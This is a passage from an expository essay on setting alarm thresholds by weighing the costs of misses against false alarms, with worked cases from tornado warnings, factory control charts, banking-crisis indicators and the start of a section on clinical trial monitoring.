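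The same figures should not be used for alarms that sound many times a day, or for a siren like Carnation's, which has repeatedly gone off by mistake and has yet to give a true alarm. In those cases, it is safer to assume that the response could fall as low as the share of alarms that people believe are real, until measurements show otherwise. It is also unclear how officials and expert committees would respond, since most of this evidence comes from households, students and online volunteers. When a trigger acts automatically, as when an exchange halts trading, the response doesn't depend on people complying when it fires. The risk is that people tired of false alarms will raise the threshold or switch the trigger off.

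## Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Anyone who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can calculate where to set the threshold. The calculation is short, and it lets people who disagree about false alarms focus on how bad each error is. The simplest version ignores the effect of false alarms on later compliance, but a designer can add it.

### The basic rule

Let F be the cost of a needless response, and let M be the amount by which a miss costs more than a timely response to the same event. Even a timely response to a real event has some cost, R. If nothing happens and nobody responds, the cost is zero. When the evidence puts the probability of the event at p, the possible costs are:

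| | Event (probability p) | No event (probability 1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond | R | F |
| Do not respond | R + M | 0 |

The average cost of responding is pR + (1 − p)F, and the average cost of not responding is pR + pM. Both contain pR, so it drops out of the comparison. Responding is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If M equals F, people should respond only when the event is more likely than not. If M is 9 times F, the threshold is 10%, and if M is 99 times F, it is 1%.

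The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and a rough ratio is often enough. An estimate that M is between 50 and 200 times F puts the threshold between about 2% and 0.5%. The rule can also be used to infer the ratio from a decision. An official who would not order an evacuation at a 10% chance of flooding is treating M as less than nine times F, and others can ask whether the official really believes that.

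A correct threshold can produce a great many false alarms. When M is 99 times F, an alarm that barely crosses the threshold is worth answering even though it will be false 99 times out of 100. Other alarms will be stronger, so the overall false-alarm ratio will be below 99%, though perhaps not far below.

Meteorologists use an equivalent rule, the cost-loss rule. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and an unprotected person loses L if it does. The rule is to protect when p is greater than C/L. F is C, and M is L − C because someone who protected in time has still paid C. F + M therefore equals L, so the two rules give the same threshold.

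*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a response costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false. In the fable, the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

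### From a probability to a threshold on the signal

Most triggers respond to a signal, such as a pressure reading or a score, rather than a probability. Bayes' theorem connects the two. The odds of an event after seeing a signal equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that signal is among events than among non-events.

The basic rule is to respond when the odds of the event exceed F/M. If b is the base rate, the odds beforehand are b/(1 − b), so people should respond when

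likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

The likelihood ratio at a given threshold is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The costs and the base rate therefore determine one point on the curve, where the slope equals the right-hand side of this formula.

In the bell-curve model from the first section, the best threshold is d/2 + ln(L)/d, where d is the separation between the two curves and L is the required likelihood ratio. The table uses a d of 2 and a base rate of 1%, so 100 of its 10,000 occasions are events.

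| M as a multiple of F | Probability threshold | Likelihood ratio required | Signal threshold | Events caught | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 99 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 11 | 2.2 | 42 | 138 | 77% |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 95% |

All three rows use the same instrument, and each threshold is correct for its costs. Moving from the second row to the third catches 42 more events and adds 1,433 false alarms, about 34 for each extra event. The change is worthwhile if M is 99 times F, but not if it is only 9 times F.

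The base rate matters as much as the costs. If the event became ten times as common, with M still at 9 times F, the required likelihood ratio would fall from 11 to 1 and the signal threshold from 2.2 to 1.0. A fixed signal threshold is right for only one base rate, so a trigger that suits the height of a storm season will fire too readily in a quiet month. When the probability threshold is lower than the base rate, people should take the precaution by default, unless the signal is reassuring, which is why drivers wear seat belts on every journey rather than waiting for a warning.

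### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up costs as if they all fell on one person. A false tornado alarm disrupts everyone in the warned area, while a miss harms the few whom the tornado hits. People also differ in what they stand to lose. A family in a mobile home has more reason to act on a small chance than a family with a basement, and a hospital that has to move patients loses far more from a false alarm than either. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a warning without a probability is making an assumption about these costs for everyone. If the forecaster states the probability, each user can apply their own threshold.

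The person who sets the threshold may not be the one harmed by a miss or a false alarm. An official whose career would survive any number of false alarms but not one miss will be tempted to set the threshold lower than is best for the public. If officials have to answer for each false alarm, they will be tempted to set it too high.

Errors in the probability are another problem. The average benefit of responding, compared with not responding, is

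(F + M) × (p − threshold)

so a small error near the threshold does little harm. If M is 9 times F and an event that the forecaster puts at 10% really has a 5% chance, responding wastes an average of half of F. But when M is very large, underestimates are expensive. With M at 99 times F, ignoring a risk that the forecaster puts at 0.5% but which is really 5% costs an average of four times F each time.

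Low thresholds also take a long time to check. If a 1% estimate is accurate, 300 alarms given at that probability will be followed by three events on average, but there is about a 5% chance that no event will follow any of them. A service that gives ten such alarms a year could wait decades to learn whether the true probability was 1% or 0.1%.

The rule also assumes that each alarm has no effect on the next. The simplest correction is to add to F the harm that a false alarm does by weakening later responses. If M is 9 times F and this harm is as large as F itself, the threshold rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. But misses can damage trust too, and that harm belongs in M. If it doubled M, the threshold would return to 10%. The correction can therefore raise or lower the threshold, and whoever makes it has to estimate both effects.

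Poor compliance does not by itself change the best threshold. If only half the people respond to each alarm, the cost of a false alarm halves, but so does the benefit of a true one. Compliance affects the best threshold only if the share of people who respond depends on where the threshold is set.

### A model of people who tire of false alarms

In Roulston and Smith's model, the threshold changes the share q of people who act on a warning. Forecasters issue a warning whenever the probability p of the event exceeds a threshold w. On a day without a warning, the expected cost is pL. On a day with one, it is qC + (1 − q)pL, because those who act pay C for protection and the rest risk losing L. The best threshold gives the lowest average cost over all days.

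In the simplest version, every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, the forecasts are accurate, and q equals w, so a 10% threshold gets 10% compliance. When protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold protects people in the largest share of events. Forecasters warn of a share 1 − w² of events, and a share w of people respond, so the share protected is w × (1 − w²).

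| Threshold w | Events with a warning | Compliance | Share protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The maximum is at 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost-loss rule would put the threshold close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the ordinary rule, but imperfect compliance could justify it.

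A more general version sets the compliance rate q equal to w raised to the power λ, where w is the threshold and λ measures the strength of the cry-wolf effect. At λ = 0, everyone complies whatever the threshold. At λ = 0.2, compliance is 40% with a threshold of 1% and 79% with a threshold of 30%. This version also allows confident forecasts to be rarer than doubtful ones, as they usually are for extreme weather.

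Raising the threshold helps most when protection is cheap, confident forecasts are common and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With C/L at 0.01 and λ at about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30% rather than 1%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. With C/L at 0.1, the largest saving is about 30%, and with C/L at 0.5, raising the threshold saves little.

People who are very intolerant of false alarms respond only to near-certain warnings. If forecasters can hardly ever give such warnings, the gain nearly disappears. For extreme weather, Roulston and Smith calculate that a 60% threshold would be best only if λ were above 1 and perhaps above 3, and that it would then save less than 5% compared with the ordinary rule. Their model therefore only weakly justifies the Met Office's threshold.

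The largest savings also depend on a stronger cry-wolf effect than researchers have measured for public warnings. In the version where all probabilities are equally common, lowering the threshold from 30% to 1% raises the false-alarm ratio from 35% to about 50%, and at λ = 0.2 compliance falls from 79% to 40%. For the same change in the ratio, the online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues implies a fall to about 76%, and the survey by Trainor and colleagues implies a fall to 73% for any protective action and 64% for sheltering.

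Roulston and Smith described the relationship between threshold and compliance as poorly understood. They added that people copy their neighbours and may remember only recent alarms, so the best threshold could change over time. Their model does not count the trust lost through misses, which makes high thresholds look better than they should. The model shows which way a cry-wolf effect should move a threshold, but a designer would need measurements of compliance to know how far to move it.

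### How much compliance a stricter threshold has to buy

A designer choosing between two thresholds does not need the full model. Suppose one threshold catches 9 of 10 events with 27 false alarms, and a stricter one catches 7 of 10 with 7 false alarms. The stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm ratio from 75% to 50%.

If we ignore the direct cost of false alarms, the number of people protected is proportional to the number of events caught multiplied by the share of people who respond. The stricter threshold protects more people only if it raises that share by a factor of more than 9/7, or about 29%. If half of the people respond at the looser threshold, more than 64% would have to respond at the stricter one. If more than 78% already respond at the looser threshold, the stricter one cannot protect more people, because more than 100% would have to respond.

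The next table applies the measured effects to this 25-point change in the false-alarm ratio, starting from 50% compliance. With the looser threshold, 45% of the people in danger are protected (50% of 9/10).

| Source of the estimate | Compliance at the stricter threshold | Share protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lim and colleagues (no effect) | 50% | 35% |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | 53% | 37% |
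| Trainor and colleagues, any action | 62% | 44% |
| Trainor and colleagues, sheltering | 77% | 54% |

Only the most pessimistic estimate favours the stricter threshold, although the estimate by Trainor and colleagues for any protective action would favour it too if fewer than about 43% of people responded at the looser threshold. But the best-controlled of these studies estimated the gain in compliance at about 6%, far short of 29%.

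The direct cost of false alarms may still justify the stricter threshold. The looser one catches two more events but adds 20 false alarms, or ten for each extra event. If compliance is the same at both, the looser threshold is better when M is more than ten times F. M is probably much larger than that for a warning that asks people to spend half an hour in the basement, but it may not be for one that evacuates a city.

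### Tornado warnings after 2011

The US National Weather Service has annual goals for its tornado warnings, rather than a threshold calculated from the costs of the two errors. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated those costs. The service reports its goals under a federal law on government performance. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Commerce Department's inspector general, lists the current ones. The table compares them with results for 2011 and 2015 from The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

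| Measure | Current goal | 2011 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | At least 72% | 75% | 58% |
| False-alarm ratio | At most 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Lead time | At least 13 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |

In 2011 the service met today's goals for detecting tornadoes and giving enough notice, but it raised too many false alarms. By 2015 it met the false alarm goal but missed the other two. Separate goals for each measure cannot show whether this was an improvement, because they don't specify how bad each error is. Brooks and Correia recommend considering detection and false alarms together when setting goals for them.

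The official detection rate differs from the one in the first section, which counted only tornadoes that had a warning before they formed. Since October 2007, the service has divided each tornado's life into one-minute segments and given partial credit for the segments that a warning covered. Segments without a warning count as zero minutes of lead time, so the official lead time falls when forecasters miss more tornadoes, even if the warnings they do issue come just as early.

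Much of the apparent drop in average lead time from 15 minutes to 8 occurred because fewer tornadoes had any warning in advance. Among tornadoes that did have one, Brooks and Correia found that the average lead time fell by about three minutes, from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

Brooks told the Monitor that forecasters' skill had not changed and that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". The best evidence for this is that detections and false alarms fell together. If forecasters had become worse at recognizing tornadoes, they should have missed more of them without also reducing their false-alarm ratio. Severe thunderstorm warnings are a useful comparison because the service was not under the same pressure to reduce false alarms for them, and their performance barely changed in 2012.

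But a higher threshold may not be the whole explanation. By the two-to-one rule from the first section, lowering the false-alarm ratio by three points should have reduced detection by about six points, but official figures show that detection fell 17 points between 2011 and 2015. The shorter default warnings account for some of the difference. The choice of years may account for more, since 2011 had many large outbreaks, and forecasters tend to make fewer of both errors on outbreak days. Bewley and colleagues, who had data up to 2022, could not determine the cause of the decline, although they noted that research pointed to a higher threshold.

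Other critics blame neglect. Gerard (2026), who had a long career at the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), argues in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* that leaders came to regard tornado warnings as a solved problem and neglected training and new tools. If so, the warnings lost quality, and lowering the threshold again would not restore it. Gerard relies on personal experience and recent cases, which cannot show how much of the decline after 2011 came from neglect. Still, both explanations could be true, and neglect could account for some of the lost detections that a higher threshold does not explain.

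### Whether the change saved lives

The case for the change came largely from the disasters of 2011. On 27 April, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama despite warnings up to 40 minutes ahead. James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, where almost 80% of warnings were false, told the Monitor he had no doubt that the high false-alarm ratio had killed people. After the Joplin tornado in May, the Weather Service concluded in an assessment that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. Brooks called this finding a key reason for the new emphasis on false alarms.

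Many people in these accounts did not respond in time, but the accounts cannot show how many more would have responded after fewer false alarms. The Joplin finding was about how often residents thought the sirens sounded, and surveys elsewhere have found that such impressions are only weakly related to the official false-alarm ratio. Brooks himself cautioned that social research on the subject is often inconclusive.

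The higher threshold appears to fail the 29% test for the average tornado. When detection falls from 75% to 58%, compliance has to rise by a factor of 75/58, or again about 29%, to offset the loss. The false-alarm ratio fell by only three points. Starting from 50% compliance, the estimates by Trainor and colleagues imply that this would raise compliance by about 3% for any protective action and 7% for sheltering, and the online experiment implies less than 1%. Even if the higher threshold caused only six of the 17 points of lost detection, as the two-to-one rule suggests, compliance would have to rise by about 9%.

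In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which found the strongest link between false alarms and deaths, Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting fewer detections in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. But Simmons told the Monitor that there was merit in reducing false alarms. Both statements can be true, since fewer false alarms would save lives if better evidence made this possible without reducing detections.

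The best defence of the change is that most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes. Eric Waage, the emergency manager of Hennepin County, Minnesota, told the Monitor that in most of his state the small ones hit cornfields and forests. If detection of the most dangerous tornadoes had slipped only from 90% to 87%, for example, a 3% rise in compliance would have made up for it. The three minutes of lost lead time may not have mattered much either. Brooks and Correia cite a study by Simmons and Sutter in which increasing lead time up to about 15 minutes reduced deaths, but increasing it further had little or no benefit.

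On this evidence, the change could have slightly raised or lowered deaths, and it is unlikely to have saved many lives. Death counts are unlikely to show its effect, because the deaths on a single day like 27 April 2011 can outweigh years of small differences.

Any benefit may therefore lie mainly in sparing people needless disruption. If each detected tornado had one warning, there were 203 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes in 2011 and 135 in 2015. For every 100 tornadoes, the service therefore avoided about 68 false alarms and lost 17 detections, which is four false alarms avoided for each detection lost. Applying the model of Brooks and Correia to a fall in detection from 70% to 50% gives five to seven. By the basic rule, and leaving compliance aside, the change was worthwhile only if failing to warn of one of these tornadoes was less than about four to seven times as bad as a false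 alarm. That is quite possible for a weak tornado in a cornfield, but very hard to believe for one heading towards a town.

### The latest figures

According to Bewley and colleagues, the service met its goal for the false-alarm ratio in nine of the twelve years from 2011 to 2022. It has not met its goals for detection and lead time since 2011. But for the tornadoes that do the most harm, those in the top three of the six strength classes, it has met its lead-time goal since 2008. The official average doesn't show this success because 97% of tornadoes are weaker.

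The published lead time also slightly overstates the service's performance. Public documents define it as the time between the warning and the tornado, but the service calculates the average over all of a tornado's one-minute segments. In December 2022, forecasters near Dallas issued a warning seven minutes after a tornado had touched down. The lead time was zero by the public definition but 2.65 minutes by the official calculation. Bewley and colleagues found that the service's method added 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the reported lead time.

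The number of warnings gives no sign that the service has since lowered its threshold much. Its director, Graham (2026), reports that it issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, and NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* gives the usual figure as about 2,900 a year. These counts are weak evidence because they also depend on the weather.

Results also differ considerably among the service's 122 local forecast offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues did not establish why, but suggested experience, training and staffing as possible reasons. An office with fewer detections and fewer false alarms than its neighbours may be using a higher threshold, and agreement on the costs of the two errors would help make thresholds more consistent. An office with fewer detections and more false alarms probably has poorer evidence or uses it less well. Gerard would have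 teams of specialists issue the warnings, which could help with this problem.

The service does not measure how the public responds to its warnings, so it cannot tell whether fewer false alarms have improved compliance. It also has no official measure of whether its warnings reduce deaths. Staff told the evaluators that they have little control over the harm a tornado does and that the number of extreme events varies greatly from year to year. Bewley and colleagues recommended measuring both public response and loss of life. NOAA agreed to assess how its communications affect what people do, but only partly accepted the recommendation on loss of life.

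## Fixing a tolerated false-alarm rate when the costs cannot be agreed

People who have to set a threshold often cannot agree how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and some of the harm is hard to measure, such as the anxiety and pain that errors cause in disease screening (*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, 2026). A common solution is to limit the rate of one error, such as false alarms to 5%, and then make the other error as rare as possible. This only postpones the argument, because every limit implies some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm.

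### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The approach comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), they observed that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis can very rarely be put into numbers. Five years later, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, they gave up on knowing whether each separate hypothesis was true and looked for rules that would not be wrong too often in the long run. For a trigger, the hypothesis is that nothing is wrong. Rejecting it when it is true is a false alarm, and accepting it when it is false is a miss.

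Let f₀(x) be how common a signal x is among non-events, and f₁(x) how common it is among events. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, of all the triggers with a false-alarm rate no higher than α, the one with the highest detection rate fires when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > c

where c is the number that makes the false-alarm rate exactly α:

P( f₁(X) / f₀(X) > c, given no event ) = α

Each signal value on which the trigger fires adds false alarms in proportion to f₀ and detections in proportion to f₁. The way to detect the most events is to start with the values that give the most detections per false alarm and work down until the false-alarm rate reaches the tolerated limit. The same method works with the errors swapped. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes limiting the share of events missed and then minimising false alarms, for cases where a miss is the more severe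 error.

The ratio f₁/f₀ is the likelihood ratio from the previous section, where the best trigger fired when it exceeded (F/M) × (1 − b)/b. Setting c equal to that expression and rearranging gives the ratio of costs that a limit implies:

M / F = (1 − b) / (b × c)

In the bell-curve model with a separation of 2, a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the signal threshold at 1.645, where the likelihood ratio c is about 3.6. The trigger catches 64% of events. The implied cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm, depends on the base rate.

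| Base rate | Implied cost of a miss | False-alarm ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.5 times F | 41% |
| 1% | 27 times F | 89% |
| 0.1% | 275 times F | 99% |

A committee that adopts 5% for all three cases treats a miss as over 100 times worse in the last case than in the first, probably without meaning to. A fixed limit also prevents better evidence from reducing false alarms. If the separation rises from 2 to 3, a trigger held at 5% catches 91% of events. With a base rate of 1% and M at 27 times F, the cost rule would use part of the improvement to cut the false-alarm rate to 2.7%, and would catch 86%.

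The 5% figure is a convention. American Scientist's *In Defense of R. A. Fisher* quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher recommending "a conventional line at .05" and adding that people who used it would not often go astray. Neyman and Pearson did not prescribe a figure and wrote that the balance "must be left to the investigator". They compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and said the answer depends on such things as whether the punishment is death or a fine.

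Keeping to a limit is also hard because designers have to estimate the false-alarm rate from past data. If they set a threshold that exactly 5% of past non-events exceeded, the true rate may well be higher, according to *Imbalanced classification* (2020). In a large sample, the chance of this is about one half. It is safer to rank the signals from past non-events and choose a stricter threshold. With only 59 non-events on record, a designer who wants to be 95% sure of staying within a 5% limit has to set the threshold at the highest signal among them. For a 1% limit, the same confidence requires at least 299 non-events.

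### Limiting false alarms over time

When a trigger checks a signal continually, the number of false alarms depends on how often it checks as well as on the false-alarm rate per check. Factories have dealt with repeated checks since the 1920s, when the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart. Workers measure samples of a product, plot the results, and investigate when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the usual average. If the measurements follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, about 0.27% of points will fall outside those limits by chance.

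The average run length to a false alarm is the average number of samples before the chart fires although nothing is wrong. It equals 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives it as about 370 samples for Shewhart's limits. Individual runs vary widely around that average, with a 24% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 samples and about a 50% chance in the first 256.

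Whether 370 is acceptable depends on how often people take samples. One a day gives about one false alarm a year, while one a minute gives about four a day. A factory that runs 100 such charts will have a false alarm somewhere in roughly every fourth round of sampling. It is therefore more useful to agree on a number of false alarms per month than on a rate per sample. (Repeated checking makes a 5% limit much looser than it sounds, which is a serious problem in clinical trials.)

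Three standard deviations seems to be another convention, since the multiple is a round number and the false-alarm rate is not. Limits at 3.09 standard deviations would give one false alarm in 500 samples, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either choice.

The disadvantage of Shewhart's limits is that they are slow to detect small changes, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, each new point still has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so detection takes 44 samples on average. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations. Let z be the latest measurement, expressed in standard deviations from the normal average. After each sample, the running total S becomes

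new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

and the chart fires when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. If k is 0.5 and every measurement comes in at z = 1, no single point looks alarming, but S grows by 0.5 each time and passes a limit of 5 on the eleventh sample. A second total does the same for downward shifts.

SigmaXL's default settings are 0.5 and 5. The table compares them with a lower limit and with Shewhart's chart, using standard calculated values.

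| Chart | Average samples to a false alarm | Average samples to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Same, for a shift of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shewhart, 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

Raising a CUSUM chart's threshold h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays the detection of a small shift by only two samples. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the general result that, for a shift of a chosen size, a CUSUM chart with its reference value k at half that size has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same run length to a false alarm. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, except that it minimises delay instead of misses. The designer still has to decide what size of shift matters, and a chart tuned to small shifts reacts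 a little more slowly to large ones.

### Early warnings of banking crises

Bank supervisors applied the same idea to a much rarer event. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they created the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use to absorb losses when the boom ends. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of any increase in the buffer, so supervisors need a warning well before a crisis.

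Economists who study such warnings often use the noise-to-signal ratio, which Kaminsky and Reinhart applied to banking and currency crises in 1999:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / detection rate

A ratio of 0 means no false alarms. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is as common in quiet times as before crises, and so is worthless. (These economists call a missed crisis a type 1 error and a false alarm a type 2 error, which is the reverse of the usual labels in statistics.)

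Choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio produces triggers that hardly ever fire. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, Borio and Drehmann (2009), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, tried this with three sets of indicators, and two of the resulting triggers caught only 8% and 15% of crises. They thought weighting the errors by their costs would be ideal if policymakers could state their preferences, but that it was hard in practice. They instead minimised the ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises.

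Borio and Drehmann settled on catching two-thirds of crises as "a good compromise", a judgment they made after seeing how the indicators performed under several rules. Elsewhere in the same article they gave three-quarters as their preferred figure. Their data contained only 13 crises, so the two figures differed by one crisis, with nine caught at two-thirds and ten at three-quarters. They advised policymakers to look at broad ranges rather than specific thresholds.

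### The credit gap

The indicator that supervisors adopted, the credit gap, grew out of work by Borio and Lowe (2002) in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*. It is the ratio of private credit (the debts of households and businesses) to GDP, minus the long-term trend of that ratio. In the third quarter of 2007, for instance, British credit was 150.3% of GDP and the trend was 136.3%, so the gap was 14 percentage points. The trend for each quarter uses only data available up to that quarter, as a supervisor at the time would have had to do.

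In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) tested the gap on 36 crises. They counted a signal as correct if a crisis began within three years, and ignored signals in the two years after a crisis started.

| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises caught | Quiet quarters with a false signal | Noise-to-signal ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
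| 4 | 83% | 29% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 69% | 16% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 12 | 53% | 8% | 0.14 |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

Without a minimum detection rate, the best threshold in the table is 14, which misses most crises. Requiring a rate of at least two-thirds gives a threshold of 10, which catches exactly 24 of the 36. Drehmann and colleagues note that requiring 50% or 75% would not change their main conclusions, and the credit gap remains a good indicator either way. But the threshold would change to 12 at 50% or 6 at 75%, so the choice of two-thirds matters a great deal to anyone setting the threshold.

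The middle columns show the percentage of crises that had at least one signal in the three years beforehand, and the percentage of quarters with false alarms. Crises occurred about once every 20 to 25 years in each country, which leaves roughly 70 quiet quarters per crisis. A threshold of 10 therefore gives about two years of false signals for every crisis, and a threshold of 2 gives six to seven years.

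### The Basel thresholds

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, made the gap its common guide for the buffer. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) uses two thresholds. Below a gap of 2 points, the guide calls for no buffer. At 10 points or more, it calls for the maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more). In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

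buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%. This sliding scale let supervisors avoid choosing a single threshold from the table. Banks start to hold a small buffer at the threshold that catches 89% of crises, and hold the full amount only at the threshold with far fewer false signals.

The two thresholds came mainly from analysis. The Basel Committee wanted the lower one to give two to three years' warning but not be crossed in normal times, and the upper one to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises, such as Japan's in the 1990s. It then chose values that fitted the historical record. Every country uses the same pair because performance did not seem to vary much between countries. National supervisors can set a different buffer if they explain why, so they could agree on the thresholds without committing to follow them.

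Three years before the British crisis that began in the third quarter of 2007, the gap passed 2. It first reached 10 one year before the crisis. With a full year's notice, banks would not have had to hold the maximum buffer until the crisis started. In Japan, three years before the 1992 crisis, the gap averaged about 12. In the final year before the crisis it averaged only 2.5, and under the guide banks would have needed almost no buffer.

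The guide would have missed Germany's 2007 crisis. Germany's gap averaged −11 in the preceding year, because German banks lost money on foreign assets and there was no credit boom at home. Under the guide, German banks would have needed extra capital in the late 1990s, although no full crisis followed. The Basel Committee points out that they came under severe strain soon afterwards, so the extra capital might have been useful even though the signal counts as a false alarm.

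### Objections to the credit gap

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) reports doubts about whether the credit-to-GDP gap suits the buffer's purpose, predicts crises well in emerging economies, and can be measured reliably. Edge and Meisenzahl showed in 2011 that the US gap changes greatly once later data revise the trend. Drehmann and colleagues replied that the gap should be judged by whether it predicts crises, and that hindsight does not improve its predictions. When the trend is calculated from both past and future data, the best threshold catches 72% of crises and gives false signals in 12% of quiet quarters, which is about as good as the original gap. This reply is convincing if the gap is used as a warning indicator, but not if it is used to measure how excessive credit is.

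Repullo and Saurina proposed using GDP growth as the guide, but it gives much worse warnings. A threshold that catches 68% of crises also gives false signals in 42% of quiet quarters. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017), in *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, suggest growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio as an alternative to its gap.

A more serious weakness is that researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same crises, which usually makes a trigger look better than it is. Borio and Drehmann ran a fairer test on related indicators, setting thresholds with data up to 2003 and applying them to 2004–2008. An indicator that combined credit with share prices gave no warning of the crisis. One that also included property prices gave a warning in several countries, including the United States, but Borio and Drehmann tested it when the crisis was already under way and everyone knew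 property was involved.

The gap is also a poor guide to when banks should be allowed to use the buffer. Britain's gap rose from 14 in the third quarter of 2007 to almost 24 in early 2009, because credit kept growing at first and then GDP fell. Following the guide would have kept the buffer at its maximum in the middle of the crisis. The Basel Committee therefore lets supervisors judge when to release the buffer.

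### Bringing preferences back in

Other economists, including Alessi and Detken, evaluate indicators by how useful they would be to a policymaker with stated preferences. If θ is the weight on missed crises, between 0 and 1, the policymaker's loss is

loss = θ × share of crises missed + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

Someone with no indicator could always act, which gives a loss of 1 − θ, or never act, which gives a loss of θ. An indicator's usefulness is the smaller of these two losses minus the loss from using the indicator. At θ = 0.5, a credit gap threshold of 10 has a loss of 0.22 and a usefulness of 0.28.

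Applied to the thresholds in the table, this measure shows the preferences behind the two-thirds rule. A threshold of 10 is best when θ is between about 0.2 and 0.5. With 70 quiet quarters per crisis, that range means a missed crisis is considered as bad as 4 to 19 years of needless buffer. For policymakers who think a miss is worse than that, a threshold of 4 or lower is better. If they think it is worse than roughly 100 years of needless buffer, keeping the buffer in place all the time is better than using any threshold in the table.

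That last preference is less extreme than it sounds, because a buffer that would save 1% of a year's GDP in a crisis is worth keeping permanently if it costs less than about 0.01% of GDP a year. Supervisors can debate those two figures more productively than whether to catch two-thirds or three-quarters of crises.

The guidance on the buffer entered European Union law through a 2013 directive, according to a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2014). It also remains in the Basel Committee's consolidated guidelines, published by the BIS, which now cover a narrower buffer for risks in a single sector, such as home loans. Some supervisors have moved away from waiting for a signal. By 2025 the Bank of England and the Dutch central bank were aiming for a buffer of 2% in normal times. A standing buffer means paying for extra capital in every quiet year, but it is already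 in place when a crisis comes from abroad or from a shock that credit data could not have predicted.

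## Controlling false alarms when data are checked repeatedly: clinical trials

A 5% limit on false alarms covers a single test. Large clinical trials run for years, and the people who oversee them check the results several times before the end, so they need a limit that covers the whole series of checks.

In most of these trials, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a comparison group, which gets a placebo or the usual care. If one group is clearly dying faster, it is hard to defend assigning more patients to it. Stata's *GSD intro*, part of the statistics program's manual, adds that stopping early can bring an effective treatment to patients sooner, or free resources from one that does not work. A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians with no other role in the trial usually checks the data. The committee sees the results for each group, but patients,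 investigators and the sponsoring company do not.

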